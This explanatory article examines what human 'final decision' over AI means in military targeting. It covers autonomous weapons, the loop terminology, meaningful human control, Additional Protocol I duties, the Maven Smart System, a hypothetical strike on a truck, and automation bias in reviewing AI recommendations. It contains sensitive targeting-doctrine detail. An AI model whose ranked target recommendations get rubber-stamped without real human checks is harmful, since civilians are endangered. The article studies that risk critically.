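# Human control and final decision authority over AI in military targeting and the use of force

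## What it means for a person to make the final decision

Military targeting is the work of finding, choosing and attacking objects and people in war. Armed forces call it a kill chain, the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it and assessing the result. Software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of this work. It searches drone video and satellite images for vehicles and ranks what it finds, and in some weapons it steers the munition or picks the object to hit. When people worry about such software, governments tend to assure them that humans remain in charge. According to an October 2026 explainer in Outlook India, Israel's military maintains that human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that the relevant weapons must remain under human control.

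These assurances are hard to assess because "the final decision" can mean quite different acts. An officer who studies images of one building and orders a strike on it has made a decision. A commander who launches a weapon that will search a valley for any radar of a certain type has also made one. A sailor who watches an automatic gun fire and does not switch it off has made one too, though in a weaker sense. The three differ in what they know when deciding and in what they could still prevent.

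### Software that advises and weapons that select

A decision support system is software that detects, identifies, ranks or recommends targets but does not itself apply force. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* explains that AI versions combine sources such as satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals, and turn them into analyses, recommendations and predictions. Ukraine's Avengers platform, for example, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People validate the targets and allocate the munitions.

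An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how this happens. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar emissions, and its software compares the readings with a generalised "target profile", for example the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not choose, and probably does not know, which object it will hit, or exactly when and where. A weapon can work this way without AI, as a landmine does. A missile that navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that a person has already picked, is not autonomous under this definition.

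The dividing line is whether a person selects the target, but it is hard to say how narrowly the person must select it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as DoD Directive 3000.09, defines this unusually precisely in its glossary. A weapon counts as only semi-autonomous if it engages individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a particular model of tank is not. The same missile could therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on whether its operator sent it against that formation or against any tank of that model it found.

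A strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to apply that distinction. Investigators who examined the wreckage of the Russian drone found a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to recognise objects visually. Outlook India, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that they concluded operators had directed the drone towards the station and the software had then picked the specific target, believed to be propane tanks. If the operators had chosen the station as their target and the software only decided where on it to strike, the case looks closer to guidance than to autonomous selection. If they had sent the drone to find something worth hitting, it was an autonomous attack. The wreckage cannot show which the operators intended, and Russia has not confirmed the investigators' finding.

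### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe the human role by reference to a "loop", meaning the cycle of detecting, deciding and attacking.

With a human in the loop, the system attacks a target only after a person authorises the attack. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described an interceptor drone that works this way. The operator selects an incoming attack drone and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor then does much of the chase by itself.

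With a human on the loop, the system attacks without a person approving each attack, but a person supervises and can stop it. The standard example is the close-in guns that protect warships from missiles. A missile may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, so the crew switches the gun to automatic and watches.

A human is out of the loop when they neither authorise nor supervise an attack at the time it happens. The simplest example is a mine that explodes under a vehicle months after soldiers laid it.

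These labels are useful, but they are not agreed legal categories, and they describe how a system is set up, not how well anyone decides. A single weapon may fit different labels in different modes. The labels also suit weapons better than decision support software, which does not attack anything itself. An officer receives the software's recommendation and separately orders a weapon to fire. In both cases, "in the loop" means only that a person acts between the machine's output and the strike.

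### Three meanings of "final decision"

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars in a valley. A person could make the final decision in any of three ways.

The officer in charge could approve each target. She looks at images of one radar at one location, considers who else is nearby, and orders a strike on it. Most people probably picture this kind of approval when a government promises human control, and Israel's description of its own procedure implies it.

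She could instead approve an attack within set limits by launching a weapon that will search a stated area for a stated period and strike whatever matches the profile of that radar. She decides on the type of target, the boundaries and the duration, and the weapon determines the individual strikes. The ICRC insists that this is still a human decision because a person always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, although some proponents speak of the weapon "deciding". It therefore holds that, since nobody can assess the individual strikes later, the commander must judge before launch whether every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.

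Or she could supervise the weapon, with the power to stop it. The weapon detects targets and fires without her approving each shot, and she decides whether to let it continue. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then both at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that work like this. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they write that people control such a system by setting its rules, choosing to activate it, and watching so they can turn it off if the situation changes. If the supervisor does not intervene, that counts as consent, which is tolerable when the targets are incoming rockets and far less so when they might be people in a street.

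The three overlap in practice. For example, a crew that supervises a ship's gun has also approved its use within limits. Even without any autonomy, it is not obvious where in a chain of command the final decision is made. In Horowitz and Scharre's example of a squad storming a building, a senior commander wrote the rules of engagement, a local commander authorised the raid, and each soldier decides in a fraction of a second whether the person in the doorway is a combatant. All of them make real decisions. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that campaigns on weapons, holds that humans must control each attack, but accepts that one attack may include several target objects. This allows some approvals within limits, but leaves open how large "one attack" may be.

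### What turns an approval into a decision

Horowitz and Scharre discuss an example from earlier critics of autonomous weapons, in which a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea what the light stands for. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that human control over the weapon is far from meaningful, even though a human fires it every time.

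Several groups have tried to define what a human decision to attack requires. In 2013, Article 36 asked for adequate information, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability for those who assess the information and carry out the attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for limits on military robots, asked for more in 2014. It wanted full awareness of the target area, active thought with enough time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre proposed three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have given them effective control of the weapon. Together, these lists yield four conditions that an approval must meet to count as a decision.

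A person making the final decision first needs information. For Article 36, this includes the target's surroundings, why a specific object has been identified as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Horowitz and Scharre call for "adequate" information and reject ICRAC's standard of "full" awareness, arguing that people have fired weapons without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult. They consider information adequate if it is enough to judge whether the attack is lawful.

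An officer may see a score of 90 per cent beside a target without understanding what it measures, which data went into it or how old they were. The ICRC wants developers of advisory software to build interfaces that show the link between inputs and outputs and do not give users more information than they can engage with. For weapons, understanding means that a trained operator knows how the weapon behaves in a given environment and where it fails.

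How much time a person needs is harder to specify. ICRAC made time a minimum standard. Horowitz and Scharre do not list it, and their examples show why a fixed minimum would be awkward. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to release a missile, yet nobody concludes that the pilot lacked control. The sensible test seems to be whether there is enough time for the checks that the particular decision requires. Seconds may be enough for an enemy fighter that a trained pilot has been following on radar, but they are not enough to establish who lives in a house.

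The last condition is that the person must actually be able to refuse. Horowitz and Scharre object to ICRAC's demand for a means of aborting an attack, because a sling stone, like most projectiles, cannot be recalled once launched, and a rule that outlaws most projectiles does little to clarify autonomy. Their objection does not apply to withholding approval before launch, and a person without that power only delays the process. Orders, quotas or an interface with no practical way to query a recommendation could all remove that power even if the system still formally requires the person's approval.

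A person can rely on machines and still have control. A fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range knows the target only through sensors and processors, and a computer guides the missile in, but the pilot still combines the readings with other knowledge of the weapon and the situation to reach a judgement. Horowitz and Scharre also accept that people can rely on one another. A pilot who bombs a target already examined by lawyers, staff and commanders need not repeat the work of those people, who remain responsible for their own choices.

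That second permission is harder to apply to decision support. When software produced the ranking in the earlier step, the officer may be approving a judgement that no person made. The ICRC warns that an officer could become a "human rubber stamp", acting on the system's output alone instead of weighing all the information reasonably available. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) attributes this problem to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking), the opacity of machine learning, and the use of statistical inference where the law requires qualitative judgement. The ICRC does not want officers to give up such tools, and thinks careful use could speed up the analysis of information and reduce civilian harm.

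### Tracking and tracing

The four conditions apply to one person at one moment. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tries to describe control over the whole arrangement of people and machines. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first test, and someone under hypnotic manipulation would fail the second. The paper turns these two tests into conditions for machines.

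The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which turns on what would happen if things were otherwise. Take a method for finding out whether children are present at a target. It tracks that fact only if two statements hold:

- if children were present, the method would indicate that they are;
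- if children were not present, the method would not indicate that they are.

A good record does not prove either statement. One image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies, but researchers found that it was reacting to snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures it was trained on had snow in them. It was right as long as new pictures resembled its training pictures, but it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

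Under the tracing condition, at least one person among those who design, operate or deploy the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. The purpose is to have someone in place who is able and motivated to prevent harm, not only someone to blame afterwards.

An imagined case illustrates the conditions. A program flags military trucks in drone video. In its training images, the military trucks were mostly on dirt tracks and the civilian ones on paved roads, so it learned to flag trucks on dirt tracks. Its developers know about this weakness but assume officers will check every truck. The officer on duty knows she will answer for the strikes she approves, but nobody has told her about the weakness, and she thinks the program is reliable. It flags a farmer's truck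 on a dirt track. She approves the strike, and a drone destroys the truck.

This was a human-in-the-loop attack with a named officer, but it fails the tracking condition because the process responded to the road surface and nothing in it would have responded to the farmer. It also fails the tracing condition because nobody both understood the program and felt answerable for its use. The developers did not feel answerable, and the officer did not understand the program. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and commanders for autonomous weapons and call it a responsibility gap, even though nobody involved meant any harm. Training the officer would close the gap in tracing. Tracking would improve too if she also had the footage, the time and the authority to reject what the program flagged, because the system, including her, could then respond to the truck.

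Control in this sense does not make an attack lawful. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon because it brings an advantage satisfies both conditions for control, and is culpable because both are satisfied. The account also sets no threshold. It acknowledges that someone must set a reasonable level of reliability for each purpose, and that people will disagree about which reasons are relevant.

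It also does not settle which of the three meanings of "final decision" is right. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda answers that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures keeps enough control even if nobody is involved at the moment of engagement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance in principle, but they doubt that commanders will really understand a weapon's accuracy, its exposure to tampering, the chance of switching it off and everything else they would have to assess just because a procedure requires it.

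### The legal duties behind the decision

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, imposes three duties for any attack. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take steps to comply with the other two duties.

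Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, assigns the main precautions to those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from an attack that would be disproportionate. The article also requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol presumes that they are, and it makes a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

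Article 57 places duties on those who plan an attack as well as on whoever gives the final approval, so that approval does not relieve the people who prepared the target of their own duties. It requires them all to do what is feasible, but it does not require a minimum review time, a particular form of approval, or a separate human approval for each object struck.

The ICRC reads the article as confirming that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that determination to a machine. One could also argue that the article prescribes an analysis, and that a machine able to complete it as well as a person would satisfy the rule. The words "those who" support the ICRC's reading, and so does the kind of judgement involved. Whether civilian harm is "excessive" is a value judgement, and the ICRC argues that even the definition of a military objective is hard to reduce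 to a formula. On either reading, people must still check whether the machine's part of the work is good enough for the attack at hand.

### Two standards and what they leave open

There are two rival phrases for how much human involvement is enough. Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British policy, and many states and campaigners have since adopted it. Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the US directive use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

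Supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" like its strength, because control suggests the power to determine what happens, whereas a person may exercise judgement over events they can hardly influence. But the phrase has no agreed definition, and Horowitz and Scharre feared that without one the debate would just shift to what "meaningful" means. They also found that people who use the phrase disagree about its legal status. Some treat it as a principle for designing and using weapons that helps forces obey existing law. Others treat it as an additional rule that would make a weapon without such control illegal, even if the weapon could comply with every existing rule. It is also unsettled whether the control must apply to each target, to each attack or to the rules under which a weapon operates.

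The American phrase is deliberately looser, and the directive's glossary does not define it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 text, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy, also noted that the new text again left the term unexplained. What counts as "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the situation, which suits a military that runs both automatic ship defences and deliberate air strikes. This flexibility also leaves the department to decide what is appropriate. The requirement concerns how weapons are designed, since they must "be designed to allow" commanders and operators to exercise judgement. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, but it does not specify how much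 judgement they must exercise either.

The difference between the two phrases is partly political. Article 36 listed "appropriate" human "judgement" among the terms for the same or a similar concept. States have not agreed on what any such term should require of them. Anews reported that in November 2026 they gave UN experts two more years to work on an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

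Both phrases came from the debate on autonomous weapons, and they fit advisory software poorly. The Department of Defense's directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A program that only ranks targets for an officer and is not part of a weapon seems to fall outside the directive, however much the officer depends on the ranking.

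## How an AI-supported target moves from detection to approval

Before an officer approves a strike, other people and the software they set up have already determined where the cameras point, which shapes in the video count as suspicious, and which of those appear on the officer's screen. American and NATO doctrine describes much of this earlier work. The main American manual is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, whose latest public edition dates from 2018. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 but did not release the new text, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

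### Planned targets and targets that turn up

Armed forces distinguish between deliberate and dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting covers potential targets that planners know about in advance, such as an airfield. Staff build a folder on each potential target and check the target against the commander's aims, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when, where and against whom it may use force. Those that pass this check, called validation, go on a target list. The army, navy and air components then nominate the targets they want attacked in a coming period, and planners merge the nominations into one list ranked by priority.

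The joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, approves, amends or rejects the list of planned targets, normally after a summary briefing. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, the approved list is itself a formal order to attack. The final decision on planned targets may therefore be one signature covering many strikes.

Dynamic targeting deals with objects that are found too late to go on the target list, and with planned targets whose circumstances have changed. It has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The "target" step includes validation, estimating civilian harm, choosing a weapon and approval. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* notes that the sequence may have to finish within minutes, and advises staff to run steps in parallel.

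Engagement authority is the delegated power to order or permit an attack on a target. In the planned process, the joint force commander usually exercises it by approving the target list. In the faster process, the commander can delegate it to the head of the air component, who can pass it to the director of the air operations centre or the chief of combat operations there. The U.S. Air Force wants it held by whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the weapon's operator. That post can delegate it to an aircrew, with criteria that must be met before a weapon is released.

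Authority to approve a strike also moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President when planners expect civilian harm above a threshold set for the theatre. The harm estimate therefore informs the decision and helps determine who makes it. If the estimate is too low, a duty officer can end up deciding on a strike that should have gone to the Secretary or the President.

### The Maven Smart System

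The best-documented decision support system is the Maven Smart System, which the US military runs on software from the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. "Maven" can mean the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in images, or only the platform that displays their output. The fullest public description of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank that reviewed unpublished Palantir documents and public demonstrations.

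The platform puts drone video, satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and mark possible targets with yellow boxes. The user can validate the label and select the object. An algorithm then proposes and ranks aircraft or launchers that could hit it, which the user can compare by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. She can order the strike and watch the result in the same system.

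Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later and let users ask the system questions in ordinary language and request possible courses of action. A former technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has supplied this capability on classified networks. The Pentagon moved to drop it in 2026, after Anthropic refused to give up its limits on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

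The evidence of Maven's benefits is mostly about efficiency. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws on interviews with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors, reports that in exercises the corps matched the performance of the best-regarded American targeting cell of the Iraq war, using roughly 20 people where that cell had more than 2,000. The comparison does not measure how often either cell picked the wrong target. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it also cites no error rate.

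Accounts of Maven's role in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 describe more than its documented functions. CSIS states that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes the head of Central Command speaking publicly of "a variety of advanced AI tools". According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, relays reports that AI also evaluated whether strikes were legal.

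The functions that CSIS describes from the public demonstrations include ranking the aircraft that could hit a target, but not ranking targets by importance, which is a bigger role. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). A Pentagon official later told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Defense One (2026) objected to reports that made Claude look like the targeting system itself, when it is one part of Maven.

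These statements can all be true, because software can propose hundreds of targets while people approve every one. The number of targets that software found first is not public. American commands keep target databases for their war plans, so many of the first day's targets were probably on file before the war began.

### One truck beside a village

Suppose a force is hunting for mobile rocket launchers. A drone films a covered truck beside a compound at the edge of a village, and the software marks it as a possible launcher. The truck and the mistakes below are imaginary, but the steps follow published doctrine, and the software resembles Maven.

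Before the truck appeared on video, commanders had made launchers a priority, and intelligence staff had chosen the areas to watch and sent the drone to one of them. The software combines the drone's video with satellite images, intercepted signals and older records, but it cannot supply what no sensor recorded. The drone arrived only twenty minutes ago, so nobody knows who parked the truck or where it came from.

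For detection, a model compares shapes in the video with patterns it learned in training. It scores each match and draws a box around those above a threshold. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. The model may mistake pipes under a tarpaulin for a launcher, or miss a real launcher under trees. Its reliability can also change from day to day. Soldiers told Probasco that an algorithm's performance had dropped when the weather changed, and that they had worked with the developers to improve it.

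NATO defines identification as reasonable certainty that an object, with a known function and location, is a valid military objective. A camera can show location and appearance, but analysts usually have to infer function. The software helps by connecting the truck to other data, perhaps a suspicious phone signal nearby and a record that lists the compound as a militia store. The analyst has to judge what those connections prove, because the phone may belong to a neighbour and the militia may have left long ago.

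*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a disputed attack during the 2019 US special forces raid on the Islamic State leader's compound in Barisha, Syria. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not establish who was in it.

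Once the analyst in the village example is satisfied, she nominates the truck, meaning she proposes it for attack and sends it up for approval. This can take very little effort. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes a demonstration of Maven in which the Pentagon's AI chief moved a detection into a targeting workflow with "left click, right click, left click". The software carries the image, coordinates and label forward, but the analyst's doubts go with them only if she writes them down and the next person reads them. Otherwise, that person can easily mistake a "possible launcher" for a confirmed one.

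The truck now competes with other targets for aircraft and staff attention. Under the commander's guidance, a launcher that threatens friendly troops may count as a time-sensitive target, which can justify diverting aircraft from other missions. Software could sort the queue by target type, threat and the time left before each target moves, and operations staff would decide whether to divert aircraft. Because the truck's place in the queue depends on its label, wrongly labeling it a launcher would also bring the strike forward.

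Trained specialists then estimate the harm to civilians. They consider the weapon, the aim point, nearby buildings and the people likely to be in them, and use software models to predict the damage. Staff also consult the no-strike list, which records protected places such as hospitals and schools. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow the casualty figures alone to determine the decision. The estimate covers bystanders but not the target, so it leaves out a farmer whom an analyst has mistaken for a fighter and targeted.

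A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement and states that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack. In Britain, a policy adviser separately considers whether a lawful strike is wise, as an essay in War on the Rocks explains. Software might retrieve the relevant rules or, if the reports from Iran are right, offer its own assessment. But a lawyer who works from the same file as everyone else may give sound legal advice based on a factual error, such as a report of a launcher that does not exist.

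The file reaches the chief of combat operations, who holds engagement authority that night. He sees the truck, its label, the harm estimate, the legal advice and a few ways to carry out the strike. He can approve the strike, refuse it, or keep the drone overhead and wait. The case looks stronger than it is because several people have checked the file, but all of them relied on one analyst's reading of twenty minutes of video.

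After approval, the software can send the target data directly to the weapon's operator. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports an example from a Palantir representative in which the platform messaged an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. American doctrine requires identification to continue during the attack, in case something changes. If children climb onto a targeted truck, someone must notice and be able to stop the attack. A pilot whose only task is to release the missile may not be watching for such changes.

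Afterwards a drone films the wreck, and an analyst records the damage. The strike counts as a success if the truck is burnt out, whatever it was carrying. NATO's doctrine also calls for a way to track civilian casualties, which requires other evidence, such as accounts from the village. If nobody collects that evidence, the database will show one launcher destroyed even if the truck was not a launcher, and anyone who later uses the entry will rely on a false record.

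If staff had known about the truck for weeks, it would have gone through the planned process, which involves a fuller target folder and a validation board. The commander could also have asked the intelligence agencies to vet it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep vetting optional because vetting every target would overstretch the agencies. This slower process gives staff more chances to discover the farmer, but it also leaves more time for the facts to change between validation and attack.

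### Choices made before the approver looks

People who never saw the truck made some of the most important choices in this example, including where to set the detection threshold. Suppose the drone's cameras cover 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. With a low threshold, the model finds 9 launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 vehicles, or about 50, so roughly 85 per cent of its 59 flags are wrong. With a higher threshold, it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the other vehicles, or about 10, but it finds only 6 launchers and misses 4. In that case, 10 of its 16 flags are wrong.

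Which setting is better depends on the circumstances. A force under rocket fire might accept many false alarms to miss fewer launchers, provided analysts have time to weed them out. But the approver sees the same yellow box under either setting, and she cannot know how much checking it needs unless someone tells her the setting and the error rates. Maven's thresholds are not public.

Ranking rules have a similar effect. A rule that favours valuable targets that are about to move will push the truck up the list, while one that also penalises weak identification would push it down. In the planned process, a draft list can contain more targets than the force has resources to attack, so planners draw a "cut line" to show which targets the force will probably reach. A small change in the ranking can move a target across that line without anyone reconsidering whether to attack it.

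The approver also cannot consider information that never reaches her. For example, the model may have missed a second launcher in open desert two kilometres away. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who can choose between military objectives offering a similar advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. An officer who sees only the truck beside the village does not know she has that choice. Software can also deliberately limit what users see. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023) describes a targeting product that shows users only the stages their role permits. This protects secrets, but it also means that whoever designs the roles shapes what each person can question.

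Outdated information is harder to notice because it looks like any other entry. When a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, an intelligence database that nobody had updated still listed the building as a military facility, according to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*. In the imagined case, the old record about the militia store made the truck more suspicious. If one program uses that record to identify the truck and another uses it to assess the threat, the approver may see two warnings that come from a single outdated fact. Discussing the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at one of its co-publishers, describes such systems as chains of algorithms whose flaws feed into one another.

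### Does an approver who sees only a shortlist still decide?

In one sense, the person asked to approve a strike on a truck clearly decides the outcome, because the truck survives if she refuses. Commanders relied on shortlists long before AI, since no general could examine every vehicle in a war zone, and they shape those lists by setting the priorities. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, quoted by Task & Purpose, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. On that view, a shortlist counts as support as long as a person can reject the strike.

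But a commander who can reject any item on a target list has less control than one who can choose from everything that could be on it. The War on the Rocks essay refers to a "triage trap", in which the workflow determines which options a commander sees. Human staff create this problem too, but a commander can ask a staff officer what she left out and why, and she can usually answer. With software, the commander can find out only if the system keeps a record of the detections it discarded and lets someone inspect them.

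Doctrine adds some pressure to accept the target list unchanged. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution commanders that removing one target can make a whole set ineffective, because planners chose the targets to work together. This advice is sensible, but it also means that refusing a target may require more justification than approving it.

We can apply Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition by asking whether the outcome would have changed if the truck had been a farmer's. It probably would not have if the approver had only a still image, a label and a score. If she could replay the video, see how old the militia record was, ask the analyst about her doubts and order another look, she would have a fair chance of noticing the difference, and she would really be deciding whether to attack this truck. She still would not have decided that it was the best target in the area. The people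 who set the search areas, thresholds and ranking rules made much of that choice for her, possibly without thinking of it as a targeting decision.

### What linked data can catch

Probasco describes the manual process used before Maven as full of potential for error. Analysts might consult several disconnected systems and carry printouts between terminals. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. People also make fatal misidentifications without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and later investigations blamed human error.

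Linked data could have saved the imaginary farmer. The U.S. Air Force describes using recorded sensor data to trace a target back to where it came from, normally to find an enemy base. If another sensor had recorded the truck earlier, the same method might have shown that it had spent the morning at a grain market. Software could run that search while the analyst studied the live video. It could also compare the dates of the records and flag that the description of the compound was years old.

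Some military thinkers want to build such checks into the process. Under the revised American doctrine, AI would compare data from several platforms to corroborate it, and targeting experts have suggested automatic comparisons with public maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly, according to NDTV. The War on the Rocks essay proposes software that generates legal, ethical and strategic arguments against each recommended strike. These proposals make a strong case for using more software in targeting, because people under time pressure tend to skip such checks. But agreement between sources means little if they share an origin, and a map that repeats the error in the military database would make everyone more confident without correcting it.

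So far there is better evidence that such checks are possible than that they have reduced harm. Shabibi found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm, but the number of strikes it supported remains secret, so it is hard to tell whether Maven reduced or increased harm. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up the same error. He also said that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

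## How people judge a machine's recommendation

Most of the checks in the targeting process depend on someone disagreeing with the software when it is wrong. In the village example, the analyst has to decide whether the label on a yellow box fits the covered truck inside it. Psychologists have studied decisions like hers for decades, first in aviation and later in medicine. They have found that people accept bad advice from machines and also reject good advice.

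### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, as Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The analyst would make one if she confirmed the label "launcher" even though she could see pipes sticking out from under the tarpaulin. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. If the software leaves a second truck unmarked and the analyst never looks at it, she may miss the real launcher. Omission errors can also endanger civilians, for example if the display shows no warning and she therefore assumes there is no school near the target.

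Commission errors are easier to study afterwards because they leave a record of a recommendation and an approval, whereas an omission error may leave none, since nobody knew there was anything to decide. Teaching commanders to be sceptical of recommendations would not solve the "triage trap" that War on the Rocks describes, because a sceptical commander still cannot choose options that the software has already removed.

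The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the USS *Vincennes*'s Aegis combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Research summarised in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that judges have also ignored helpful AI recommendations about bail. Rejecting many recommendations therefore does not necessarily make someone a good reviewer.

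### A thousand nominations

Consider a hypothetical case in which software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. An independent reviewer examines the evidence for each target and decides for herself, while a deferential reviewer examines the same evidence but objects only to obvious errors.

| | Independent reviewer | Deferential reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations stopped | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
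| Valid nominations rejected | 45 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Total approved | 875 | 971 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 20 | 80 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 2.3% | 8.2% |

The independent reviewer prevents 60 more wrong strikes than her colleague, but she also prevents 36 more strikes on valid targets. Most people would probably accept that trade, though some of those 36 targets could be launchers that go on to fire at a town.

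The two reviewers' approval rates, 87.5 and 97.1 per cent, do not reliably show who is more careful, because an approval rate also depends on the quality of the list. If better software produced another 1,000 nominations, of which only 20 were wrong, a careful reviewer might reject 16 of the wrong ones and 13 valid ones. She would approve 971, as the deferential reviewer did, but only 4 of her approvals would be wrong, compared with 80 of the deferential reviewer's. Someone who rejected 29 nominations at random would have the same approval rate too.

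The approval rate is more useful when the software's error rate is known. If 100 nominations are wrong and a reviewer rejects only 29 in total, she has approved at least 71 wrong ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for organising software testing, uses the same logic to argue that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. In war the error rate may be unknown, because measuring it depends on someone investigating the strikes afterwards.

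Researchers therefore try to count four outcomes separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls them correct adherence (following right advice), detrimental adherence (following wrong advice), corrective override (rejecting wrong advice) and detrimental override (rejecting right advice). In the table, the independent reviewer has a corrective override rate of 80 per cent and a detrimental override rate of 5 per cent. Her colleague's rates are 20 per cent and 1 per cent.

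Even these measures can mislead. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person who agrees with a machine might have reached the same answer alone. One solution, used in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), is to ask people for their own answer first and study only the cases where the machine's differs.

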